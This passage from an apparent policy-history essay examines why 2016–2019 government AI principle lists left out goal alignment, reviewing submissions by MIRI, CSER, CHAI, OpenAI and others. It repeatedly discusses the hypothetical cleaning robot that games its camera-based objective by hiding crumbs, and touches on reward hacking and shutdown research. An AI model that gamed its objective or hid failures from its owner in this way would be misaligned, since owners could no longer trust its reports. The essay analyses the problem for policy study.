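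The worry is reasonable, but officials already tended to think of AI's dangers as things people do with it, and the AI-risk organisations probably reinforced that habit. Brundage and colleagues noted that a congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a report for the Department of Homeland Security had already raised the malicious use of AI. In the EU draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence worried about people being identified without their consent, machines that pass as human, and governments that score their citizens. The experts discussed these uses mainly in terms of consent, freedom and fundamental rights.

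Some of the advice on misuse would also have helped with misaligned goals. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to use "red teams", groups of experts who try to make a system fail, and to look for safety problems as well as security flaws.

### The weapons entry in the EU draft

The EU draft of December 2018 listed lethal autonomous weapons as one of five "critical concerns". The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence warned that these weapons could operate without "meaningful human control" and lead to an uncontrollable arms race. The signatories of the 2015 letter had made both points. The experts also gave the counterargument that autonomous weapons can reduce collateral damage, for example by sparing children.

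The 52 experts pointed to the European Parliament, which had passed a resolution on autonomous weapons on 12 September 2018, and said they stood with the Parliament. The Parliament could have taken its ideas from AI researchers, from other campaigners or from the talks in Geneva, which had begun before the letter. The letter could also have influenced the experts directly, since Tallinn had signed it and was one of them. But "meaningful human control" was a standard phrase in the debate by 2018, so the wording does not show where the experts got it.

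AI researchers may have helped make the subject respectable, which may have made the resolution easier to pass. Even if they did, they gained little. The entry was in a part of the draft on which the experts said they had not reached agreement, and none of their ten requirements was about weapons.

Weapons are a use of AI, so they did not fit well in a list of properties that every system should have. Goal alignment would have fitted much better. However, the experts could support their paragraph on weapons with a resolution from an elected parliament, but they cited no such authority in their footnote on the loss of value alignment.

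## The case that drafters declined what they were offered: the White House consultation of 2016

In 2016 the White House asked the public for advice on AI. Alignment researchers responded by explaining in plain language how a machine can pursue the wrong goal and proposing research on the problem. That October the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American government, published its report and advised that concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. Of the early consultations, this one best supports the explanation that drafters chose not to use what alignment researchers offered.

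The officials did refuse to let concerns about superintelligence shape policy. But the researchers had mostly asked for research, and a companion plan included much of that research. None of them seems to have asked the government to require that a system's goals match what people intend, so the officials never had to turn that request down.

### What the White House wanted to know

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed 11 topics on which the office wanted advice. These included safety and control, the law, the most important gaps in AI research, and whether prizes could speed up useful applications. The notice appeared on 27 June, answers were due by 22 July, and the office said it would not consider responses over 2,000 words.

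The consultation's stated purpose was "recommending directions for research and determining challenges and opportunities in this field". The office did not ask what properties an AI system should have. Respondents could still have suggested some under the topic of governance, or under the last topic, which was anything else about AI policy they thought important.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profits and companies, according to Felten and Lyons (2016), the two White House advisers who announced their release. The office's compilation, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), opens with a company's thoughtful essay on predicting breakdowns in city services. Respondent 8 recommends "Clarke's three laws", probably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Respondent 9 asks whether officials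 have seen *Terminator*, and Respondent 10 welcomes the new artificial overlords. An official who read the file in order would have seen all of these long before MIRI's response, which is number 84.

### Laughter in Pittsburgh

As the consultation opened, the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held a two-day workshop on AI safety and control in Pittsburgh. MIRI's staff attended, according to a newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website. The fullest account is *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, by an attendee who worried about advanced AI and was surprised that almost nobody else there did.

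Most speakers discussed the reliability of current systems, such as driverless cars and medical software. When Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called superintelligence the elephant in the room, the audience was amused. Richard Mallah of FLI warned that even a slight mismatch between an AI's values and human values could end very badly. The audience listened politely, but nobody asked him about it in the panel that followed.

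Dario Amodei got a better reception for a similar message. He summarised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, including flawed objectives and reward hacking, and said it was too early to work directly on the risks of superintelligence. Many other speakers also mentioned how hard it is to choose a good objective for a machine. The attendee thought the paper covered much the same ground as MIRI's work in different language, and that mainstream researchers had received it more warmly. So the audience in Pittsburgh was willing to discuss misaligned goals as long as nobody connected them with superintelligence.

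Some speakers saw public fear as a danger in itself. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, said that an accident could frighten the public and freeze AI research, and that many people whom AI would have saved would die as a result. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, which a public backlash had largely kept out of Europe. An official who agreed with them would have had a reason to keep alarming scenarios, even plausible ones, out of a government report.

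The notes are one attendee's selection, and the attendee admits that they overstate how often superintelligence came up. They also record a panel on what the government should do about AI safety. No panellist was willing to say that the government should regulate AI designs, though the panellists supported standards for certification.

### Shovel-ready topics

At least six of the 161 responses came from AI-risk organisations, their founders or OpenAI. MIRI later published excerpts:

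- Nick Bostrom of FHI named four "shovel ready" research topics: scalable oversight, interruptibility, reward hacking and value learning.
- Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn a "security mindset". Lawmakers and computer security experts expect clever people to look for loopholes, and Critch thought a very capable machine might find its way around its designers' constraints in the same way.
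- Anthony Aguirre of FLI compared AI to the genie who grants the letter of a wish but not its spirit. Aguirre asked for more funding for 18 research topics, from corrigibility to "computational sympathy".
- Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that AI systems would eventually have to understand their users' values and be aligned with them. Public money could help researchers to start early.
- Huw Price of Cambridge recalled the mathematician I. J. Good, who had suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes. Good had added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead.

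Nate Soares wrote MIRI's main response, which MIRI published in full. He said researchers worried that "the programmed goals may not match the intended goals", not that machines would become conscious and rebel. Any official could have understood this definition of misaligned goals. Soares compared the problem to writing a tax code. Legislators find it hard to design incentives that work as they intend, even though taxpayers have some goodwill and common sense, and a machine might have neither.

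Soares then sorted the research into three kinds: work on describing the right objective, on making systems pursue it reliably, and on making them safe when the designers have made a mistake. The last kind included the shutdown problem. Like Bostrom's list, this gave the White House what it had asked for, a guide to deciding which research to fund.

### The sceptics wrote too

The two main professional societies expressed doubts about superintelligence. Stephen Smith, on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical of the prospect Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence*. Sven Koenig, on behalf of the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained that the media featured the opinions of "celebrity non-experts". Koenig thought superintelligence was decades away and might never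 arrive.

Business and free-market groups agreed. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce said that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. *Public Interest Comment*, which Hagemann (2016) wrote for the Niskanen Center, a libertarian advocacy group, asked officials to avoid talk of doomsday and to regulate only once harm became a realistic prospect.

An official with no way to settle a dispute about the distant future could reasonably side with the professional societies. But the sceptics were mostly arguing against something the alignment researchers had not said. Day's objection was about sentience, which Soares had explicitly set aside. Hagemann even cited MIRI's research agenda in arguing for leaving AI alone, as evidence that researchers were already thinking carefully about how machines make decisions.

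The AAAI's response is the most surprising, because Smith dismissed superintelligence but still wrote that AI systems in critical roles must work according to "values aligned with prospective human users and society". This came closer to stating a required property than anything in the excerpts from the AI-risk organisations, though Smith admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such values into a machine. The AAAI also went further than MIRI on regulation, suggesting that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

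### The answer in October

Felten helped shape the outcome from the start. The safety workshop was his idea, and he co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the report. In May, before the consultation opened, he wrote that current AI was nothing like the adaptable intelligence of humans. He was right, but the remark suggests that superintelligence was never likely to get much space in the report.

In the report, the National Science and Technology Council estimated that general AI, which could match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, was at least decades away. It also argued that near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. The Council said officials should address existing safety, security and privacy problems, fund research on longer-term ones, and watch for milestones that might show general AI approaching,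 such as a robot that could do all the routine housework a person can.

President Obama made a similar point in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted. He said that if people watched the right benchmarks, future generations would be able to see general AI coming and work out what to do.

This argument is sensible if AI improves gradually and safety research goes quickly, but much weaker if the research takes decades or the warning comes late. It doesn't count against a requirement on goals, though. Checking for misaligned goals would help with an ordinary cleaning robot as well as a superintelligent one, so by the council's own reasoning the check was worth having in either case.

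The council knew about the ordinary version of the problem. It quoted the five ways the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems* could go wrong, including covering up messes, and summed them up as the problem of giving machines "common sense".

That description fits a robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical socket, but not one that hides a mess. Progress in AI will probably give robots common sense, but a more capable robot would only hide the mess better. An official who treated the two problems as one would have seen less need for a rule about goals.

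### What fairness got

The report's treatment of fairness is the best evidence that the omission was a choice. One of the council's 23 recommendations was that federal agencies using AI in important decisions about individuals take extra care to ensure, based on evidence, that the systems are effective and fair. Another was that agencies review the terms of their grants to state and local governments, so that any AI bought with the money for such decisions is transparent and supported by evidence of fairness.

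The corresponding recommendation on safety is addressed to AI and safety professionals, who "should work together" toward a mature field of safety engineering. The recommendations therefore gave agencies a specific task for unfair systems, but none for systems with the wrong goals. The council could have asked agencies to check that their software maximises what they want it to. It already had the example of the cleaning robot, and such a recommendation would not have needed a new law.

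Part of the reason is that there had already been a scandal over fairness, while the cleaning robot was hypothetical. Speakers at the workshops kept citing an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which had found evidence of racial bias in risk scores that some American judges used. The word "effective" in the recommendation might also cover some misaligned goals, since a system that meets its target without doing its job is not effective. But the recommendation applied only to decisions about individuals, and an agency might have measured effectiveness with the same flawed score that the system was maximising.

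The drafters had read about misaligned goals and were willing to make requests of federal agencies, but none of their requests addressed that problem.

### The plan that fewer people read

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which the National Science and Technology Council released alongside the report, makes the case look much weaker. CRA (2016), an association of computing researchers, noted that the plan received less press than the report. Jason Matheny, formerly of FHI, co-chaired the task force that wrote the plan, and the task force drew on the public responses.

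The plan lists "goal misspecification" among the main challenges for AI safety, meaning that the goals people program into a system "may not match the goals that were intended by the programmer". This is very close to Soares's wording. But a footnote credits a Defense Department presentation from March 2015, more than a year before Soares wrote, so the task force may have got the idea from there. If so, some military engineers had recognised the problem without MIRI's help.

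A separate passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" calls for research on checking that a system which rewrites its own software keeps to its designers' goals, confining systems while people evaluate them, value learning, and values that survive self-modification.

The table compares the main requests with what the council published in the two documents.

| Request | Who made it | What the council published |
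|---|---|---|
| Research on value learning | Bostrom, Soares, Goodfellow | The plan calls for it, to keep self-modifying systems safe |
| Research on reward hacking | Bostrom | The report quotes the cleaning robot; the plan lists goal misspecification |
| Research on scalable oversight | Bostrom | The report quotes it as a practical problem |
| Research on interruptibility | Bostrom, Soares | Nothing as specific; the plan says that widely trusted systems tend to let users recover control |
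| More support for safety research | Aguirre, Soares, Goodfellow | The plan calls for additional investment, without naming a sum |
| No broad regulation for now | Soares | The report notes that most respondents agreed |

The researchers did well, considering that they sent only half a dozen of the 161 letters. The main limit on their success was that the plan did not say how much of any future research budget should go to safety. The American government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The task force also tied value learning to machines that rewrite themselves, which made value learning look like a problem for the distant future. It treated goal misspecification as a general problem, but none of the ten areas it proposed for technical standards, which included safety, privacy and security, dealt with whether a system's goals were the right ones. Such a standard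 would have been hard to write anyway, since nobody could measure a trained system's goals in 2016.

MIRI called the overall result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI "reasonable". An organisation has some reason to be polite when a government first takes its subject seriously, but MIRI could have welcomed the attention and still complained that something was missing.

Others did complain. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) mocked the council for comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and suspected officials of playing down AI's impact to avoid alarming people. He had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, and wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system.

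Hibbard proposed requiring developers to publish what a system was for and how it worked. This would have given outsiders a chance to notice a mismatch between the two, and it did not depend on any unsolved mathematics. But Hibbard published the proposal in late November, more than a month after the report.

### The request nobody made

Soares advised the White House against "broad regulatory interventions", because experts were very uncertain about AI's future and AI could do much good in the meantime. The council reported that respondents generally agreed broad regulation would be inadvisable, and MIRI shared that view. It would be unfair to blame officials for not imposing regulation that the leading alignment organisation had advised against.

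But MIRI could have opposed a new AI law and still asked federal agencies to check the goals of the systems they bought, since neither a recommendation to agencies nor a principle is broad regulation. Its full response does not include this request, and neither do the excerpts from FHI, FLI and OpenAI. The researchers answered the question they were given, which was mainly about research, and the 2,000-word limit left little room for anything else.

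It is therefore impossible to know how the officials would have responded to such a proposal. They would almost certainly have rejected a binding duty on developers, since they wanted to start from existing regulations and adapt them where necessary. They would have been much more likely to accept a sentence next to the recommendation on fairness. Felten's subcommittee had already printed the cleaning robot example, and Matheny's task force had accepted that programmed goals can differ from intended ones.

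The consultation also weakens one version of the supply-side explanation, that drafters elsewhere had no usable wording. An American government document published in October 2016 contained a clear, one-sentence description of misaligned goals. It was in the public domain, so the EU experts could have copied it word for word two years later.

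## What AI-risk organisations told governments, 2017–2020

By the end of 2016, an American government plan explicitly mentioned misaligned goals. Over the next three years, AI-risk organisations had several chances to ask for a requirement based on that passage. Organisations worried about advanced AI gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2017, commented on the EU experts' draft in the winter of 2018–19, and responded to both of the American standards agency's consultations in 2019.

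In five submissions from 2019, these organisations and their allies asked for safety research, security methods, test facilities and audits. None of the submissions included a request that officials add goal alignment, value alignment or corrigibility to a list of required properties. This is good evidence for the supply-side explanation, although the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley did explain misaligned goals at length in its submission and described an audit that could have caught the cleaning robot. The American government received that submission two months after the EU guidelines came out.

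### What the Lords heard

The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017. Anyone could submit up to six sides of evidence until 6 September, according to the committee's *Call for evidence* (2017). AI Business reported in *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017) that the committee had released about 200 items by October.

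Simon Beard wrote CSER's *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) with help from Avin, Belfield and others. In his summary, he argued that the peers should care about who receives the benefits of AI as well as how large the benefits are. He then discussed the potential for future advances to pose catastrophic risk, and what governments might do. He allowed that intervention could make the problem worse as well as better. Flynn was telling would-be policy workers something similar that year.

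FHI also sent written evidence. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary from a British think tank, describes it as "explicit about long-term AI safety concerns" and mentions an offer to help with policy thinking. Bostrom, the best-known author on superintelligence, appeared in person. UK Parliament lists him with two computer scientists, Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, as the witnesses for the committee's first eight questions. According to The Entrepreneurs Network, he did not go into the risks there. This may be because the peers asked about other things.

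The peers then concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. They had heard about catastrophic risk from both Oxford and Cambridge, so they clearly chose to discount it. It is less clear whether they rejected any advice on goal alignment. Neither Beard's summary nor the think tank's description mentions a requirement that a system's goals match what people intend, though the full evidence could contain one.

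The AI-risk organisations already had contacts in London. On 19 July, while the committee was still collecting evidence, Bostrom and Avin spoke at a meeting for parliamentarians on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?", according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, chaired the meeting. Another speaker was Edward Felten, who had co-chaired the subcommittee behind the White House report. FHI, CSER and FLI had also given joint evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee the year before (*Oral evidence*, 2016).

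The peers also heard from people who thought such worries absurd. Wallace (2017), in *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. He saw little or no evidence for "hyperbolic fears" about AI, among which he listed job losses, loss of privacy, bias and human extinction. The peers nonetheless put fairness and data privacy among their five principles, though they left extinction out. Lobbying alone evidently doesn't explain that omission, since Wallace had dismissed all these concerns. The peers must have seen a difference between the subjects themselves, probably that biased software already existed in 2017 and superintelligent machines did not.

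### Fifteen methods from Cambridge

Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER sent the most important submission for the EU guidelines. They commented on the most detailed official list while the experts could still change it, and CSER exists to study existential risk.

In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group*, Avin and Belfield called the group's draft an important, concrete step forward and its list of ten requirements useful. They singled out two of the ten, robustness and safety, which they thought "work best as stand-alone requirements". A robust system is secure and copes with errors, they wrote, and a safe one does not harm users, resources or the environment. Each has its own large field of study. They compared AI to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it was reliable, resilient to attack and safe for the people using it.

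The experts then merged the two, so the final version went against the only preference Avin and Belfield had expressed about the list's structure. The experts were merging most of the list at the time, so this is little sign of hostility. But it shows that even a mild preference from an AI-risk organisation, and one that was easy to grant, could go unmet.

The bridge analogy leaves out the risk that an AI system will pursue the wrong goal, because a bridge has no goals. Robustness and safety cover nearly everything that can go wrong with a bridge, including collapse and sabotage, but they do not obviously cover a robot that works without any malfunction and hides crumbs instead of cleaning them up.

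The experts had also asked for further methods that developers could use to meet the requirements, and most of the submission answers that request. Avin and Belfield offered fifteen, mostly from the report on malicious use that they had co-written the year before:

- **Finding and fixing weaknesses.** They suggested mathematical proofs that software works as intended, automatic security testing, secure chips, red teams, confidential reporting of flaws, and using AI to repair insecure code.
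- **Limiting access.** A company can let customers use a model over the internet without handing it over, which lets the company cap the speed of use and ban harmful uses. Researchers can assess the risks before they publish, or share some results only with trusted groups.
- **Protecting personal data.** Developers can add noise to training data, or use methods that let several hospitals train one system without showing each other their records.
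- **Watching for trouble.** Governments could monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI, as they monitor fissile material. Forecasters could track abilities that would help attackers, and employees who raise concerns could have legal protection.
- **Telling a better story.** They wanted people to describe AI as a "dual-use" technology, good for both helpful and harmful purposes, and to drop the "robot apocalypse" and its cheerful opposite.

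Some of these methods would incidentally help with misaligned goals. A red team might look under the rug and find the crumbs the cleaning robot had hidden there, or an employee who knew about them might tell someone. A formal proof that a system will "operate as intended" sounds closest to alignment but would probably not help at all, because engineers can only prove that software meets a written specification. They had done this for a compiler and for the core of an operating system, where it is fairly clear what the software should do. The cleaning robot's specification would be to reduce the dirt its camera sees, and a robot that hides crumbs under the rug meets it.

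Avin and Belfield wrote so much about misuse partly because the material was ready and they had already discussed it with several European governments and companies. They could also quote an official document in support. The EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, published on 7 December 2018, called for a better understanding of how people might abuse AI for malicious purposes, and they quoted that passage. The EU had no comparable passage on misaligned goals, although the American plan of 2016 did.

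### The invitation to discuss longer-term concerns

The draft's sub-section on longer-term concerns was the obvious place for an AI-risk organisation to comment. It covered several speculative scenarios, including the loss of value alignment in self-improving AI. The 52 experts described the probability as perhaps very low and the possible harm as very high, which is roughly the kind of risk CSER studies. They could not agree on the sub-section and asked respondents for "specific input" on it.

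CSER published Avin and Belfield's text on its website as the full submission, and they posted it again on a forum for the effective altruism movement. Neither version mentions the sub-section, general AI or value alignment. If they raised any of these topics in the consultation's online form, they left them out of what they published.

Their dislike of the "robot apocalypse" story suggests one motive. If a centre with "existential risk" in its name had defended a paragraph on self-improving machines, it would have confirmed some readers' suspicions, and the centre had other requests to make. That is a guess, and a simpler guess is that two busy people answered the question they had the most material on.

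They could have commented without defending any speculation. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence stated in the sub-section's first sentence that current AI needs scientists and engineers to "precisely specify its targets". Alignment researchers had spent years explaining that engineers often fail to do this. The robot's makers specified its target precisely, but it was the wrong target. A respondent could have corrected the sentence in a few lines about ordinary products, with an example from 2016.

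At least one organisation took up the invitation. In its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the Center for Data Innovation called the long-term concerns "closer to science fiction than science" and asked the experts to exclude them. If the concerns stayed, it wanted a matching section on the long-term benefits of unforeseeable advances. It quoted the head of a robotics company who thought a scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, as someone was to accidentally build a space station from Lego.

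An expert who wanted to keep the sub-section therefore faced a clear published objection, and CSER had published nothing to help answer it.

### What industry and rights groups asked for

The Center for Data Innovation wanted much more removed. It opposed the requirements for transparency and explainability, saying that they held software to a standard nobody applied to human decisions and might force companies to reveal their code. It also opposed telling people when they were dealing with a machine, and thought weapons were outside the experts' remit. The experts kept both the transparency requirement and the duty to tell people they were dealing with a machine, despite these objections. Industry-friendly opposition therefore did not decide what went into the EU list, just as it had not in London.

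In place of explainability, the think tank recommended "algorithmic accountability", meaning controls that let an operator verify that algorithms "work in accordance with its intentions" and correct any harmful outcomes. Surprisingly, this is closer to goal alignment than anything in CSER's submission. It is narrower in that it refers only to the operator's intentions, and a bank that operates a credit-scoring system may intend things that its customers would not. But the robot's owner is its operator, and an owner who could verify that the robot works as intended would find the crumbs.

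The think tank liked the language of intentions because it sounded practical and left companies in charge. It was not trying to help alignment researchers, whose long-term worries it had just asked the experts to delete. Because the think tank liked this language, it is harder to argue that businesses would have strongly opposed any clause on intended goals.

Rights groups focused on people already affected by AI systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, wanted stronger rights of appeal, better auditing, and public hearings before an AI system was used in a community. It supported the goal of trustworthy AI but warned that the trustworthiness of many current models was still hypothetical, because researchers were far from solving harmful bias. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, joined Swiss researchers in telling the experts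 that "trustworthy AI" was not an appropriate framework.

Unlike CSER, the digital rights group wrote text that the experts could paste in. It drafted nine questions for the checklist at the end of the guidelines. One reads "Is/are the system(s) being used as intended?" Another concerns the effects of several AI systems interacting. The first is about people misusing a system, but an alignment researcher could have edited it slightly to ask whether the system itself is doing what people intended, and sent that as a tenth question.

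### Four letters to the American standards agency

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes measurement and technical standards for the American government. In May 2019 it asked for help with a plan for federal work on AI standards (NIST, 2019). *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* lists nearly 100 responses, including ones from Google, Microsoft and Bank of America. MIRI, which had written to the White House in 2016, is not on the list. Three of the letters came from organisations with a serious interest in advanced AI, and one of those organisations wrote again in July.

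#### The coalition's five ideas

On 6 June the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) sent a joint letter with Belfield and another Cambridge researcher. The first of the three was still part of FHI, so the letter represents much of the AI-risk field. It begins by arguing that companies adopt a standard when customers, courts or insurers reward them for it, but nobody buys fundamental safety research. The market demand officials see for standards will therefore be smaller than the real need, and safety will be neglected unless the government steps in.

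They offered five ideas:

1. certificates for systems whose developers have trained them to withstand unfamiliar or hostile inputs;
2. a common scale for how explainable a system is;
3. a shared vocabulary for explanations in fields such as finance and health care;
4. a standard for safety during research and development, such as a checklist on which researchers record a precise specification, the steps they took for robustness, and their methods of assurance;
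5. declarations in a form that other software can read, in which developers state, for example, which side effects they have considered.

The fourth and fifth are closest to goal alignment. The coalition cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and later DeepMind work, and defined side effects relative to a system's "intended goals". A declaration could also reveal conflicts of interest. A mapping service, for instance, should declare whether sponsors influence the routes it recommends, which is a question about whose interests the system serves. But a precise specification can still be wrong, and the makers of the cleaning robot could have completed the checklist honestly by writing down the camera score.

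The letter's other requests were a national AI testbed, funding for safety research, and a signal that federal agencies would later require the products they buy to meet the standards. MIRI had not asked for any such purchasing signal in 2016, so the field had learned something about how governments can secure compliance without passing a law.

The coalition then praised the lists that omit goal alignment, without mentioning the omission. It wanted American standards to help realise the OECD principles, which were a few weeks old, and it recommended the EU checklist as a useful starting place. Some signatories may have regarded goals as part of "safety", a word that appears in both lists and that alignment researchers use for their own field. An official with no background in the subject would not have known to read the word that way.

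#### Berkeley's audit

The Center for Human Compatible AI was much bolder in its letter. It told NIST that nearly all of AI rests on a mistake, because engineers give machines fixed objectives to pursue, but people "are unable to specify objectives fully and correctly in real-world situations". Its example of the damage was social media systems that learn to maximise clicks. The centre presented as its alternative the approach of the off-switch game, in which a machine that is unsure of a person's goals defers to that person.

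The letter claimed slightly more than the research had established. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that a robot may stop deferring to someone who makes mistakes, but the letter stated the good result without that caveat. It did say that the centre was still working on how to accommodate human imperfection.

The audit came next. The centre thought that checking for bugs and security holes was not enough, and described three further steps:

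1. Identify everything the system can affect.
2. Define what would count as benefit and harm, including changes to people's state of mind.
3. Analyse and test whether the system does good within that range.

For the cleaning robot, the first step would cover the floor, the rug and what the owner believes about them. In the second, hidden crumbs would count as a harm, and perhaps so would the owner's false belief that the floor is clean. In the third, somebody would look under the rug. People can inspect this form of goal alignment without reading the goal inside a neural network.

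The letter then described how such a test might work on a real product. Any company whose AI software had enough American users would have to pay for an independent study of its effects on them, lasting perhaps from one month to ten years. The company would vary something at random, such as which people see its advertisements, so that the auditor could separate the software's effects from the traits of the people who choose to use it. The auditor might examine whether users regret using the product or cannot stop, and whether their memory, attention or dealings with other people have changed.

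This was a serious proposal for products already used by millions, and it avoided the problem that had stopped earlier ideas. Nobody in 2019 could measure a recommendation system's goals, but a researcher could measure whether its users wished they had spent the evening differently. However, a ten-year study of an app would be out of date long before it ended, might find harm without finding the cause, and would miss a system that behaved well until it had a chance to behave badly. Somebody would also still have to decide how much regret was too much.

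The centre described all this but did not ask for it by name. The new standards it considered particularly important were published statements of possible side effects, the user studies, and rules for publishing dangerous research. The statements resemble the environmental impact reports that builders file, and would at least make a company think about what its system might do besides its job. When asked what a government should promote, the centre, which was the leading academic one for alignment, suggested that the federal government endorse "AI safety", "AI transparency" and "AI accountability", three principles that were already on the official lists.

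#### OpenAI admits there is no standard

OpenAI (2019) wrote to NIST on 10 June. It defined AI safety broadly, including assurances that increasingly powerful systems will act on the human values "imparted to them by their developers or operators". This describes value alignment without using the term. OpenAI did not ask NIST to require such assurances because, it said, there was "insufficient agreement" among technical people about what a standard for assuring safety would be.

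OpenAI suggested that NIST hold workshops and build an AI Safety Testbed with computers for testing, a few real robots, and a public collection of hazardous simulated worlds. It thought researchers might eventually agree on a set of these worlds in which a company could test a factory robot before putting it to work. It also wanted a standard requiring AI forecasts to include a clear question, a probability and a deadline, so that officials could learn whose predictions deserved attention.

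OpenAI's statement to NIST that the standard did not exist is the best support from the time for the claim that the research was not ready, because OpenAI had every reason to sound confident to a standards agency. But the statement was about a technical test. NIST could have listed a property as part of trustworthiness before anyone could measure it, and it soon did so with other properties.

#### The comment form

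That summer NIST published a draft plan that listed characteristics of trustworthy AI: accuracy, reliability, robustness, security, explainability, safety and privacy. It invited comments on a form with columns for the line number, the reason for a change and the exact replacement text, which made it very easy to propose additions.

The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) sent NIST ten comments on 19 July. They asked NIST to add "fairness and accountability" to the list, to include a sentence on keeping systems robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycles, and to have audits consider the broader consequences of using a system. They also asked NIST to delete a remark that system owners could ultimately decide which risks to accept, because other people may bear those risks.

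These are sensible edits. But the people who suggested them knew the alignment literature well, and when they had the chance to add to an official list of properties, they asked for fairness. It is the clearest case on record of goal alignment being missing because nobody proposed it, rather than because it was refused. It came too late to have affected the EU or OECD texts.

Business groups had different priorities. The Business Roundtable (2019), which represents chief executives of large American companies, asked for a framework that would spur innovation. Alignment researchers were competing for attention with the senders of dozens of similar letters.

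### The submissions side by side

In the table, "not found" means that a response may exist. The last two rows are consultations from 2020 whose responses remain unchecked.

| Body | Date | Respondent | Main requests | Alignment content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords AI committee | 2017 | Beard, for CSER | Fair distribution of benefits; attention to catastrophic risk; care over how government intervenes | Catastrophic risk; no requirement on goals in the summary |
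| House of Lords AI committee | 2017 | FHI | Offered to help with policy thinking | Long-term AI safety; exact proposals not found |
| House of Lords AI committee | 2017 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, CSER's sister organisation | Not found | Not found |
| EU expert group | Early 2019 | Avin and Belfield, for CSER | Keep robustness and safety separate; fifteen further methods, mostly against misuse | None by name |
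| EU expert group | Early 2019 | FHI, FLI, MIRI | Not found | Not found |
| NIST, request for information | June 2019 | Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | Five ideas for standards; research money; a testbed; use in federal purchasing | Side effects relative to intended goals; no requirement |
| NIST, request for information | June 2019 | Center for Human Compatible AI | Statements of side effects; user studies; publication rules | Full account of misaligned goals; an audit of whether systems do good; no named requirement |
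| NIST, request for information | June 2019 | OpenAI | Workshops; a safety testbed; a standard for forecasts | Acting on human values, as part of a definition |
| NIST, draft plan | July 2019 | Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | Add fairness and accountability to the list; ten edits in all | None |
| US budget office, draft guidance on regulating AI | 2020 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
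| European Commission, White Paper on AI | 2020 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### How much the silence proves

The submissions support the supply-side explanation, at least for 2019. None from that year proposed a requirement on goals, so drafters had no such proposal to reject. Most of the people who wrote were governance researchers, and they asked for measures they knew about: standards bodies, security practice and purchasing rules. The letters from Berkeley and OpenAI, which technical alignment researchers helped write, did raise the problem of goals. That fits the view that the lists would have been different if more technical people had been involved.

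The organisations may have said more to governments than their public submissions show. Jaan Tallinn was one of the EU experts and could speak in meetings that produced no public submission. Officials also met researchers at events like the one in Westminster. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the EU draft, and one of them could have been an alignment researcher writing as a private citizen. A clause missing from CSER's text is therefore limited evidence of what the whole field told governments.

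The silence on general AI also does not show what drafters would have done if asked. Avin and Belfield may have left it out because they had gathered that raising it was hopeless. In that case the drafters' attitude caused the silence, and the two explanations are harder to separate than they look. Nothing in CSER's published text suggests this, but people seldom use a submission to list requests they have given up on.

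The two refusals are easier to interpret, and neither was a refusal of goal alignment. The peers set aside catastrophic risk in 2018, and the EU experts merged robustness with safety in 2019.

### From catastrophe to checklists, and back

Between 2017 and 2019 the submissions changed more in manner than in aim. In 2017 CSER and FHI raised catastrophic risk directly with the Lords. By 2019 their colleagues were sending NIST line edits and giving "long-term" dangers only a clause or two. These letters were far more useful to officials, who could act on a proposed sentence but do very little with a warning. However, they left little room for the one subject that only these organisations were likely to raise, while many other people were asking for fairness.

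It is unclear whether the trend continued in 2020, but by 2022 the organisations were clearly bolder. In comments on NIST's draft framework for managing AI risk, the Future of Life Institute raised catastrophic risks and the "loyalty of AI systems", a phrase close in meaning to goal alignment. Respondents find it much easier to raise a subject once a government has named it, and by then the Centre for the Governance of AI could quote the British government, which had written in 2021 that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

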